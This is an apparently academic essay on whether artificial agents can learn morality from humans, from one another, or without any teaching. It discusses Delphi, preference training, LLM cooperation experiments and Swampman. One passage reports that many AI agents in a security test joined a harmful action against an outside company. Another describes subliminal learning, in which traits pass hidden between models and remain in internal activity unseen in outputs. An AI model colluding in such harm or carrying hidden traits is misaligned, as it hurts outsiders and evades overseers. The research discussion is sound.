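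A second method is to infer people's values from their behaviour. The program considers several hypotheses about what a person wants, calculates how likely the person's choices would be under each, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit best. Suppose a hospital robot observes a nurse who can go home on time or stay with a frightened patient. She will stay on 80 per cent of evenings if she cares more about the patient, and on 20 per cent if she cares more about her free time. The robot initially treats the two hypotheses as equally likely. After she stays on three evenings out of four, the odds that she cares more about the patient are (0.8³ × 0.2) to (0.2³ × 0.8), or 16 to 1.

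The robot's conclusion depends on the hypotheses it started with. The nurse may stay because her bus is always late, but the robot cannot infer this if nobody included it as a hypothesis. Even when the robot is right about what she values, it has only learned a fact about her, and it needs a further goal before it helps patients itself.

Researchers can also train a system directly on moral judgements, as they did with Delphi. They collect descriptions of situations, ask people to judge each one, and adjust the system until its answers match the ones people gave.

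The fourth method uses preference ratings. A language model writes two replies to the same request and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model to give each reply a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores. If people prefer A three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher, because e^1.1 is about 3. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Turing's point about the poem applies here too, since a choice between two replies does not tell the model why one was better. People also sometimes prefer a reply that flatters them to one that is correct.

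In the last method, people write down principles. Stenseke describes a version called constitutional AI, in which the model answers harmful requests and then revises its answers in response to criticism based on the principles. The model can produce this criticism itself and can compare answers in place of human raters, but humans still choose the principles. Anthropic, which introduced the method in 2022, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that explains the reasons behind many of its instructions. Explaining a rule gives a learner reasons it can apply to cases the rule does not mention, though the learner may not understand them.

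### The Delphi experiment

The Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, put Delphi online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They started from a language model already trained on common-sense questions, because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. Delphi learned to classify killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

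*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the human label on 92.8 per cent of new examples. The language model GPT-3 matched it on 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent when its prompt included examples, and GPT-4 matched it on 79.5 per cent without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict human moral judgements. But Delphi had an advantage, because its training labels came from the same collection as the test. An answer that differed from those labels for a good reason would also have been marked wrong.

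Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the examples. It had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary text and common-sense questions before its moral training began.

The public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Jiang and colleagues admitted Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry, which it should never have accepted. Despite these problems, people had sent it more than four million queries by 2022.

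Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated white Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system trained on such judgements can at best imitate the views these people held at the time. They also object that many of the judgements, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, are not about ethics. Their main objection is that ethics develops through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace; in Woolman's New Jersey, such an average would have approved of slavery.

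By 2026, general-purpose chatbots had largely taken over Delphi's role. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text, then use methods such as preference ratings and written principles, so moral teaching is one part of a much broader training. Someone who asks a chatbot about running a red light can also ask for its reasons and dispute them, which Delphi's short verdicts did not allow. The comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence of how well these newer systems would do on Delphi's test, and even a perfect score would not show that they understood the answers.

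### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that depends on humans even more than Delphi did. In the distant future, computer scientists build a database of human moral decisions that covers almost any circumstance. Each entry, or "snapshot", records the physical facts of a situation, the relationships between the people in it, and what somebody did. When the machine has to act, it gathers the same kinds of facts with its sensors and internet searches. It then finds a snapshot that matches in every relevant respect and does what the human did.

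Suppose the machine has to negotiate with a hostage-taker. It records the number of hostages, the entrances to the building, the man's history and the presence of reporters. It finds a snapshot in which a human negotiator faced a similar situation and imitates her, including how she explained her decisions to the police. If the hostage-taker does something she did not have to deal with, the machine searches again.

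Gudmunsen uses the example of the Moral Decision Machine against several arguments that machines can never respond adequately to moral reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that no set of rules captures morality well enough for somebody without moral judgement to apply it, and that machines can only apply rules. The Moral Decision Machine needs no moral rules, because it copies decisions that humans made using their judgement. It also has no emotions or evolutionary history. Gudmunsen thinks that it still acts for the same reasons as the humans in its database and that, since the average human responds adequately to moral reasons, the machine does too.

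Gudmunsen accepts that the machine would be erratic. After an hour of patient negotiation, it might take its next snapshot from an aggressive officer who stormed the building. It would also repeat people's mistakes. But most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons, and people who make occasional mistakes are still moral agents. To the objection that the machine isn't using its own judgement, he replies that a person who uses a calculator still acts for her own reasons, and that the database is inside the machine, as a brain is inside a person.

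The machine's designers would not need a snapshot for every possible arrangement of facts, because most differences between situations do not matter morally, but someone has to decide which ones do. A machine that treated Elsie's and Tom's questions about their dead relatives as the same in every relevant way would give one of them the wrong answer. To tell the questions apart, it needs a standard of relevance that accounts for why the truth would help Tom and not Elsie. If the designers supply that standard, they have already exercised much of the judgement the machine was supposed to do without.

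It is also doubtful that the machine responds to the same reasons as the humans it copies. If everyone in the database had ignored the suffering of foreigners, the machine would ignore it too, even if its sensors recorded it clearly. The machine's actions depend on how people responded to a reason, so they fit the reason only when those people's responses did.

### What is wrong with deferring

Gudmunsen does not think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it depends entirely on moral deference. Deferring on a moral question means accepting someone else's answer as settling it, whatever other evidence you have. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about the issues herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

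Many philosophers think something is wrong with Eleanor's belief, but they disagree about what. They would not object if she had asked her friend for the time of a train. They also don't usually object to children who believe what their parents tell them about right and wrong, or to adults who take moral advice and think it over.

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She does not grasp why eating meat is wrong, so she might fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. Gudmunsen thinks this explanation does not count against the Moral Decision Machine, which he says has moral understanding because it responds adequately to moral reasons. But he allowed earlier that the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts for. If Hills is right that understanding means grasping how reasons support conclusions, the machine seems to lack moral understanding.

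Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa think the difficulty with relying on others' moral judgement is knowing whom to trust, because it is hard to tell whose judgement is better than your own. The machine does not face this difficulty. It has no moral judgement of its own, so it is justified in relying on people, as a blind person is in relying on directions.

The third explanation does count against the machine. Robert Howell thinks beliefs we get by deferring to others may not fit our character, and Andreas Mogensen thinks they are inauthentic because they do not express who we are. Gudmunsen interprets this as a loss of autonomy. If deference undermines autonomy, and responsibility requires autonomy, then the machine is not responsible for anything it does. He suggests the same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback and, more tentatively, of language models.

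However, deferring does not usually excuse people. A soldier who shoots prisoners because he trusts his officer's moral judgement is to blame, since he could have thought about it himself, just as Eleanor could have thought about meat. The Moral Decision Machine differs from both because it can only defer. Its problem is that it cannot think about moral questions for itself, and a machine could learn a great deal from humans without lacking that ability.

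Yang argues against humans deferring to machines. Suppose a machine gets 95 per cent of its moral judgements right. If a decision takes five judgements in a row, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, and for ten it is below 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them along the way. It would also apply to people, so it gives no reason to prefer human judgement. Yang's better argument is that humans remain responsible for the outcome, and so have a reason to keep thinking. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, who say that we should heed a machine's advice rather than defer to it, considering it carefully but still deciding for ourselves.

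The same distinction is useful for machines that learn from us. A machine that heeded its teachers would treat their judgements as evidence and could conclude that the teachers were mistaken.

### From deferring to understanding

Children begin by deferring to their parents and can still become moral agents. The girl who had to share her sweets may later see why sharing is kind, and then it no longer matters that her parents once made her do it. A defender of machine learning can say the same about a trained model. Learning what is wrong with lying may be an easier way to predict thousands of human judgements about it than remembering every case. Unlike the Moral Decision Machine, a trained model also does not look up what a particular person did each time it acts.

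This shows only that training could produce understanding. A learner that no longer needs its teacher may still not understand, since a pupil who has memorised the answers doesn't need the teacher either. We need tests that a learner would pass if it understood and would probably fail if it were only imitating.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. It recommends testing models on cases that resemble familiar ones but differ in what is morally relevant. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. This may raise other concerns, but it is not incest, and a model that objects to it as incest is probably reacting to the words.

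Schröder and colleagues (2025) made small changes of this kind in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. In one scenario, someone cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the altered version, to shave him. The wording barely changes, but the moral difference is large. People's ratings changed much more than the models' ratings did. We would expect this if the models were relying on resemblance to text they had seen.

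Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no". A model might therefore advise against an action when asked whether to do it, but in favour of the same action when asked whether to refrain from it. People did not have this bias. The researchers think it probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so some of that training may have made the models' advice worse.

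These results count against the models tested, but newer ones may do better. The results also do not show that those models understood nothing. Human moral judgements change with wording too, though not always in the same ways, and we do not conclude from this that people only imitate their parents. Good results would also be hard to interpret, especially if the test questions had appeared in the training text.

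In a more demanding test, researchers would train a model on thousands of examples that treat mockery as cruel, along with a few that approve of mocking people who stammer. A model that only imitated its examples would learn the exception, while one that understood why mockery is cruel might notice that the reason applies equally to people who stammer, and say so. It would be even stronger evidence of understanding if the model then acted on this during a task, when nobody had asked for its moral opinion.

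### Agents who have never met a human

TJ, Semler's extraterrestrial, could belong to a species that has never heard of humans but whose members keep promises, resent cheats, forgive those who apologise, and argue about how much they owe to strangers. It would be absurd to deny that they are moral agents because no human had taught them, or to say that a lesson from a human would make them moral agents, so human teaching is not part of what it is to be a moral agent.

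A defender could claim instead that moral agents must learn from some moral agent, human or not, as TJ's people presumably learned from their parents. But this cannot be right either, unless moral agents have always existed, because the first ones would have had nobody to learn from. The defender might reply that there was no first moral agent, and that our ancestors slowly taught one another as they learned to make demands and answer them. That is quite plausible, but it means that a group can acquire morality without a teacher who already has it.

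Becoming a moral agent may not even require a group. In *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a philosophical novel by the twelfth-century writer Ibn Tufayl, a boy raised by a doe grows up on an island with no other people. Before he meets another person, he works out that he should protect the plants and animals around him, and he frees those in trouble. A real child would be very unlikely to manage this and might not even learn to speak, which supports the causal claim that humans need other people to develop morally. But readers can easily understand Hayy as someone who responds to moral reasons. Darwall could say that Hayy does not yet understand what he owes to anyone who can make demands of him. If so, Hayy lacks somebody to answer to, but nothing in Darwall's argument requires that somebody to be human.

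## The view that artificial agents can learn morality from one another

If a group can work out a morality without a teacher who already has one, perhaps a group of machines could do so without us. One claim is that an artificial agent could become a moral agent by learning only from other artificial agents. A further claim is that this would be better than learning from humans, because a machine that got its values from people could only repeat our opinions. Hardly anyone would say that a moral agent must have artificial teachers, since no human has ever needed them.

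### Why a non-human view might be useful

Gudmunsen gives the best argument for preferring machines that do not get their values from us, although he recommends evolving them. He starts from the premise that human nature biases all our theories, and that consulting more humans cannot correct a bias they all share. Intelligent aliens might correct it, and he thinks artificial systems may be the best available substitute. But a machine could do this only if it had its own nature and values.

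He also cites research on cognitive diversity, or differences in how group members see problems and look for solutions. In computer simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, groups of varied problem solvers often did better than groups of the best individuals, provided the problem was hard and everyone was reasonably good at it. Studies of real teams give mixed results, which Gudmunsen attributes partly to diverse teams having more conflict.

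Suppose three people estimate how many hours a day a caged hen is in distress. The true figure is 10, but all three say 4 because they cannot read a hen's face. A machine that estimates 16 is as far off as they are, but including its estimate raises the average from 4 to 7. A machine that had learned from the three people would estimate 4 and leave the average unchanged. However, an independent machine might also estimate 0, which would lower the average to 3. An independent view is useful only if its errors differ from ours in a way that brings the average closer to the truth, and on moral questions we usually have no true figure to compare it with.

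Gudmunsen argues that even a mistaken suggestion from a machine can make people re-examine something they had taken for granted. That is true, but a machine could do this without being a moral agent. Chess programs have changed how grandmasters think about openings, though nobody holds the programs morally responsible. Gudmunsen himself expects evolved agents that fall short of moral agency to be useful in the same way. So his argument gives us a reason to want machines with unfamiliar values, but it doesn't settle whether machines can get moral values from one another.

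### How agents can teach one another to cooperate

The usual model of how cooperation arises is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two robots from different firms can each help the other unload its lorry or refuse. In each cell of the table, the first number is the robot's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
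| **Robot refuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the robots meet only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each.

Repeated meetings can make helping the better choice. Suppose the partner helps until the robot first refuses, then never helps again. If the chance of another meeting is always w, a robot that always helps earns 3/(1 − w) points in total on average, while one that always refuses earns 5 + w/(1 − w). When w is 0.8, they meet five times on average, and helping earns 15 points against 9 for refusing. When w is 0.2, helping earns 3.75 and refusing 5.25. The totals are equal when w is 0.5.

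A robot that learns by trial and error could discover this from its partner's reactions, without a human telling it to be helpful. But if its partner always refuses, the robot learns to stop helping, because it gets 0 when it helps and 1 when it doesn't.

The philosopher Peter Danielson studied a version without repetition in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His agents were short computer programs that could inspect each other before they moved. Some always cooperated and some always defected. Conditional cooperators cooperated with any agent that would cooperate with them. Reciprocal cooperators were less generous, and cooperated only with agents that would otherwise have defected. With the payoffs above, one game against each type gives these scores:

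| Type of agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Danielson considered reciprocal cooperators moral in a limited sense, because they keep their arrangements with cooperative partners even when cheating would score higher. They needed no concern for others to do this, so his result suggests that even a self-interested agent could have reason to accept some moral constraints. But the reciprocal cooperator gets the highest score by exploiting agents that cooperate no matter what. A nurse who looked after only patients who could make trouble for her would be following the same policy, and we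 would not say she understood why patients need care.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards based on moral theories. Their utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. In the lorry game, this agent would earn 6 for helping and 5 for refusing if its partner helps, and 5 for helping and 2 for refusing if its partner refuses, so it would learn to help everyone. Another agent loses points if it defects against a partner that has just cooperated. A third gets its full reward whenever the two payoffs are equal, so it earns as much when both robots refuse as when both help.

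In later work with larger mixed groups, the same researchers found that some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. This is a clear case of peer learning, but the moral content came from the people who wrote the rewards. The selfish agents learned that cooperating with such partners brought them more reward, and they could learn to defect again if those partners left.

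### Conventions among language models

Researchers can study richer interactions with language models, because the models can read about what other agents did and decide how to respond. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models could settle on a convention with nobody in charge. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

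At first the agents rarely matched. By the fifteenth round, groups built from three of the four models had agreed on a single letter, while groups built from the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always ended up with A, because individual agents already preferred it. But groups could develop a bias even when their members had none. Agents built on Llama 3.1 had no significant preference between Q and M before their first game. If an agent then failed twice, playing M and then Q, it chose M next about 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. These differences added up as the agents played, so the group tended to settle on M, a bias that testing the agents one at a time would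 not have revealed.

Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always played the other letter, to find out how many it takes to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

The lowest figure is worrying for anyone who hopes machines will teach one another well. If a company adds one stubborn agent to a group and all the others adopt its values, they have learned from a peer, but the company chose what they learned. On Gudmunsen's causal-source test, the company might then be the source of what the whole group does, so learning from peers does not guarantee that an agent's values are its own. Gudmunsen does not think ordinary competition among artificial organisms takes away their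 autonomy, even though the competitors are agents. The same could be true of a group in which many members influence one another a little.

### Cooperation across generations

Unlike matching letters, cooperation often requires a sacrifice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether generosity would spread among agents that could learn from their predecessors. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents were donors, and each donor's partner received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it and could only hope that its reputation would lead others to treat it well.

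In the standard theory of such games, a policy of helping only those with a good reputation can resist free riders if

qb > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's reputation. (The formula resembles Hamilton's rule, with reputation in place of relatedness.) If the benefit is twice the cost, q has to be more than a half. Vallinder and Hughes told each donor what its partner had given in the previous round, what that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

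After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new ones replaced the rest, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs with each of three models that are now old. Among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose sharply in three of the five runs. The first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its resources on average in those runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Among copies of GPT-4o, cooperation declined slightly in all five runs. One first-generation agent planned to start by donating 20 per cent, and one from the tenth generation planned to start with 6 per cent. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied a good deal from run to run.

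In another version, a donor could give up some of its own resources to take away twice as much from its partner. The Claude agents did this in only 0.06 per cent of encounters but ended up richer than before. The Gemini agents did it in about 14 per cent and became much poorer. Because this option helped one society and damaged another, letting agents discipline one another is not a reliable way to make them cooperative.

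It is also unclear how much the agents learned from one another. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often meaner. The trend could therefore come from what each model tends to write when asked for a strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by including a condition without selection, in which success does not affect which agents survive. If behaviour changes just as much in that condition, selection cannot be the explanation. Its agents also do not know the rules of their market, so they cannot plan around them, whereas Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their own resources and explained that the better-performing half would survive.

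Cooperation in one game may not carry over to another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that every model tested cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund.

### When is a shared practice a moral norm?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that suits everyone as long as others follow it too, though a different pattern would have worked as well. If everyone in Britain started driving on the right tomorrow, you would have good reason to join them, but not if everyone started running over pedestrians. Psychologists following Elliot Turiel have found that even young children understand this difference. Many think it would be fine to wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

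The groups in the naming game developed conventions in this sense. An agent has no reason to play M once the others play Q, so it should switch. An agent that likewise avoided cruelty only while others avoided it would not have learned what is wrong with cruelty.

Agents can behave alike without following a social norm or even a convention. Suppose all the robots in a warehouse keep left because the charging points are on that side. If one went right, no other robot would object. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes this kind of point against studies that treat similar behaviour as evidence of a social norm. Social norms depend on shared expectations, and people enforce them through approval, reputation and their choice of whom to deal with.

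Language models can develop some of this enforcement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents formed "metanorms" through conversation. A metanorm, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term, is a norm about enforcing norms, such as a rule to punish anyone who lets a cheat go unpunished. Such agents share more than a habit, but their norms may still not be moral. Criminal gangs, for example, enforce silence and may also punish members who fail to enforce it.

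Evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is conflicting. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which studied the same site, did not find robust socialisation. Both could be right, since agents might copy the style of a community's posts without influencing one another's views much.

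In a more controlled test, *NormGym* (2026) places language-model agents in unfamiliar communities whose norms they have to infer. The agents learned only from their own violations, not from seeing others obey or break a norm. Training them to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, made them somewhat better at following norms but hardly better at learning from others' behaviour. Agents that cannot learn from others which actions are forbidden are unlikely to learn from them why those actions are wrong.

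### Learning the wrong things

Peers may also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it may become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

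Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they retrained the whole student model instead of using LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small addition to the model. It also usually disappeared when the student's standard opening instructions were different in testing than in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after retraining a whole model. They also found it between models that differed in their initial settings, training text or architecture.

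Transfer was much weaker between different models than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, the student's preference exceeded that of every untreated student in 97 per cent of runs, and in those runs its probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds weaker transfer between different models. This difference is not very reassuring, because artificial peers will often be copies of one model, as they were in the naming and donation experiments.

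A trait can also survive a long chain of teachers and students. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained models to prefer owls, then trained each new model on number lists from the previous one for ten generations. The first students mentioned owls in about 56 per cent of their answers to questions about animals, and the tenth generation still did so in 21 per cent, whereas the original model never did in 300 answers. These figures may be unusually high, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models for producing plenty of usable number lists. When they removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of the preference, which a check of their answers alone would have missed.

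A fondness for owls is harmless, but if contempt for some group of people spread in the same way, every machine in a community might come to share it without having seen any reason for or against it. People also pick up attitudes from one another without noticing, but they don't learn anything about morality by doing so.

Repeatedly training models on other models' output can also make their answers worse, as Vo and colleagues mention. One reason is that rare views get lost. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's answers condemns a practice that the rest accept, and the next model learns from 100 of those answers chosen at random. The chance that none of them condemns the practice is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a view that drops out is unlikely to return. A view like John Woolman's opposition to slavery could be lost this way. One remedy is to mix in real-world data, but this usually comes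 from people, so using it gives up some of the independence that made peer learning attractive.

Groups may also do harm together. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that many AI agents in a security test had joined in a harmful action against an outside company. This evidence shows that having peers does not protect agents from learning bad values, but it does not rule out machines learning morality from one another, because human peers also teach each other prejudice and draw each other into crime.

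### Human learning at second hand

A more basic problem with the experiments on language models is that the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they interacted with one another. Much of that writing concerns fairness and revenge, and some of it discusses the prisoner's dilemma and how best to play it. Developers then usually train the models further to give answers that people approve of. When such agents come to reward generosity, it is therefore unclear whether they learned to do so from one another or from people.

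Suppose two strangers who grew up on the same novels are shipwrecked on an island and soon agree to share their food. They brought their idea of fairness with them and only had a chance to use it on the island, so we would not conclude that they learned it there.

The problem affects some results more than others. The 24 agents are unlikely to have learned from human writing to prefer M to Q, so their interactions probably produced that convention. Vallinder and Hughes's results are harder to interpret, because generosity is a common subject in human writing. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some games may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's. That could explain part of the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, and the companies' different training methods could explain more of it.

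Researchers could reduce the problem by disguising the game or by not explaining its rules. They could also try to remove every discussion of cooperation from the model's training text, but removing enough would be very hard. A model could still learn a lot about cooperation from fairy tales, which are full of broken promises and people who share their last piece of bread.

This matters most for the claim that peer learning is better because it avoids reproducing human views. Language models that teach one another start with human ideas, and further conversation may only rearrange them. The rearrangement might be new to us, but it would not be the independent view that Gudmunsen wants.

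His own plan to connect an evolved artificial chimpanzee to a language model faces the same difficulty. He considers the worry that the model's human assumptions would undermine the chimpanzee's autonomy, and replies that humans did not invent their own languages either. That is a reasonable point about autonomy, but it doesn't help with the search for a non-human view. If the chimpanzee valued something we have no concept for, the language model might describe it as loyalty or politeness, and we would never learn what was unusual about it.

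### Agents with no human data

Better evidence would come from agents that have never learned from human text or human judgements. Danielson's programs do not qualify, because he wrote their strategies himself. But the agents of Tennant and colleagues learned their strategies by trial and error, and the robots that shared food evolved theirs. These agents and robots had no human examples to copy, so their behaviour must come from the rules of the game, the rewards and their interactions with one another. Some forms of cooperation can therefore develop without a human teacher.

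Agents can also become extremely skilled this way. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a group of agents has no such rules for judging whether its morality has improved. If researchers reward agents for sharing, we should expect them to share, and we learn little about whether they could have come to value sharing by themselves.

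Moral discussion also requires some kind of language. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies how artificial agents that play many rounds of language games can develop shared ways of communicating about what they observe. Agents that built a language like this could complain and make excuses to one another without using our words.

Suppose researchers put such agents in a world where they had to find food, could help or injure one another, and were rewarded only for their own welfare. Some agents would be too weak ever to return a favour or take revenge. If the others protected them even when nobody could see and there was nothing to gain, reciprocity would not explain this behaviour, and the agents could not have copied it from humans. It would be more impressive if they forgave an injury after discovering it was an accident,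 and if an agent that had learned to protect one kind of weak member also protected a kind it had never met.

If the agents' norms resembled ours, the agreement would be stronger evidence that the norms were correct than agreement among language models, because the agents would have developed their norms independently of ours. It still might not show that the norms were correct, since any creatures that live together and compete for food may need similar rules. If the norms were very different, they might offer the outside view that Gudmunsen hopes for, as long as someone could translate them. The agents that researchers have trained without human data so far can learn to share food or agree on a signal, but they are too simple for this kind of test because they cannot yet argue about who deserves the food.

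## Whether an agent's past matters in itself

Suppose artificial agents one day learned to argue about who deserves the food, and a power surge turned an idle computer's memory into an exact copy of one of them. The copy could argue as well as the original, although it had never been trained or met another agent. Functionalists would say that if the original is a moral agent, the copy is too. Someone who thinks a moral agent must have evolved, or must have learned its morality from others, has to say only the original is one.

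### Swampman and other instant agents

Philosophers usually discuss this question using human duplicates. In the best-known example, from 1987, Donald Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise these friends, because he had never met them, and did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all.

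Suppose the first thing Swampman comes across is a child drowning in the swamp, and he wades in and pulls her out. Davidson would have done this because she was about to die. If Swampman has no thoughts, he did not do it for that or any other reason.

Writers on responsibility use similar examples, which David Zimmerman calls "instant agents". In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) discusses Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and who can give up any of her values. Mele thinks that if Athena is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does. He does not claim that she is possible, because Davidson may be right that thoughts depend on an agent's past.

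Mele's "minutelings" avoid this difficulty. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one the complete psychology of a real person, including apparent memories. The new being wakes up, has to make a serious moral decision, and lives for no more than a minute. Mele thinks a minuteling can have beliefs even if Davidson is right about Athena, because its psychology comes from someone with an ordinary past. He is undecided about whether it is responsible for its decision.

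### What the duplicates lack

If Athena or Swampman can respond to moral reasons, having evolved is not part of what it is to be a moral agent. Evolution could still be causally necessary for producing moral agents, since a chance lightning strike like the one that creates Swampman is not a realistic way to produce one.

The duplicates are less of a problem for the reproduction requirement, because Swampman can reproduce and maintain himself as well as Davidson could. He counts only against the claim about lineage.

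Athena is a harder case for the learning requirement than Hayy, who had no teacher but spent years on his island working things out. Athena has not worked anything out. If she already understands why cruelty is wrong, it is hard to see what a teacher could add, except perhaps someone to answer to, and she can find such a person now.

Creativity is a present capacity, so Swampman has as much of it as Davidson had. If he met Elsie in the care home, he would be as likely as Davidson to think of a kind and truthful reply. According to *Creativity Reconsidered*, a creative agent must already have produced something novel and valuable, which Swampman has not. But this would exclude him only until he finished his first good article, and nobody would say that finishing it made him a moral agent. The duplicates are a problem for the creativity requirement only if they have no thoughts, in which case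 Swampman's reply to Elsie would be noise without meaning.

### Millikan's account of meaning

The best argument that the past matters comes from Ruth Millikan's theory of what makes a mental state be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Something in the frog's visual system responds to the object, and the system for catching prey uses this response to aim the tongue. For Millikan, what the response means depends on how such responses helped earlier frogs, and so helped preserve the system that uses them. They helped only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the response means that there is food there.

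This explains how a frog can be wrong. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at a small dark pellet if someone flicks one past it. The frog's history implies that snapping at the pellet is a mistake, because its ancestors did not survive by eating pellets. A list of the frog's dispositions would include snapping at both, without implying that either was a mistake.

The same theory can apply to moral thoughts, whether selection or learning gave them their function:

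1. A moral agent must be able to represent such facts as that an action would hurt someone, or would be wrong.
2. An inner state represents something only if it has a suitable history of selection or learning.
3. A chance duplicate's inner states have no such history.
4. Therefore, a chance duplicate is not a moral agent.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, and the third is true by stipulation, so the dispute is about the second.

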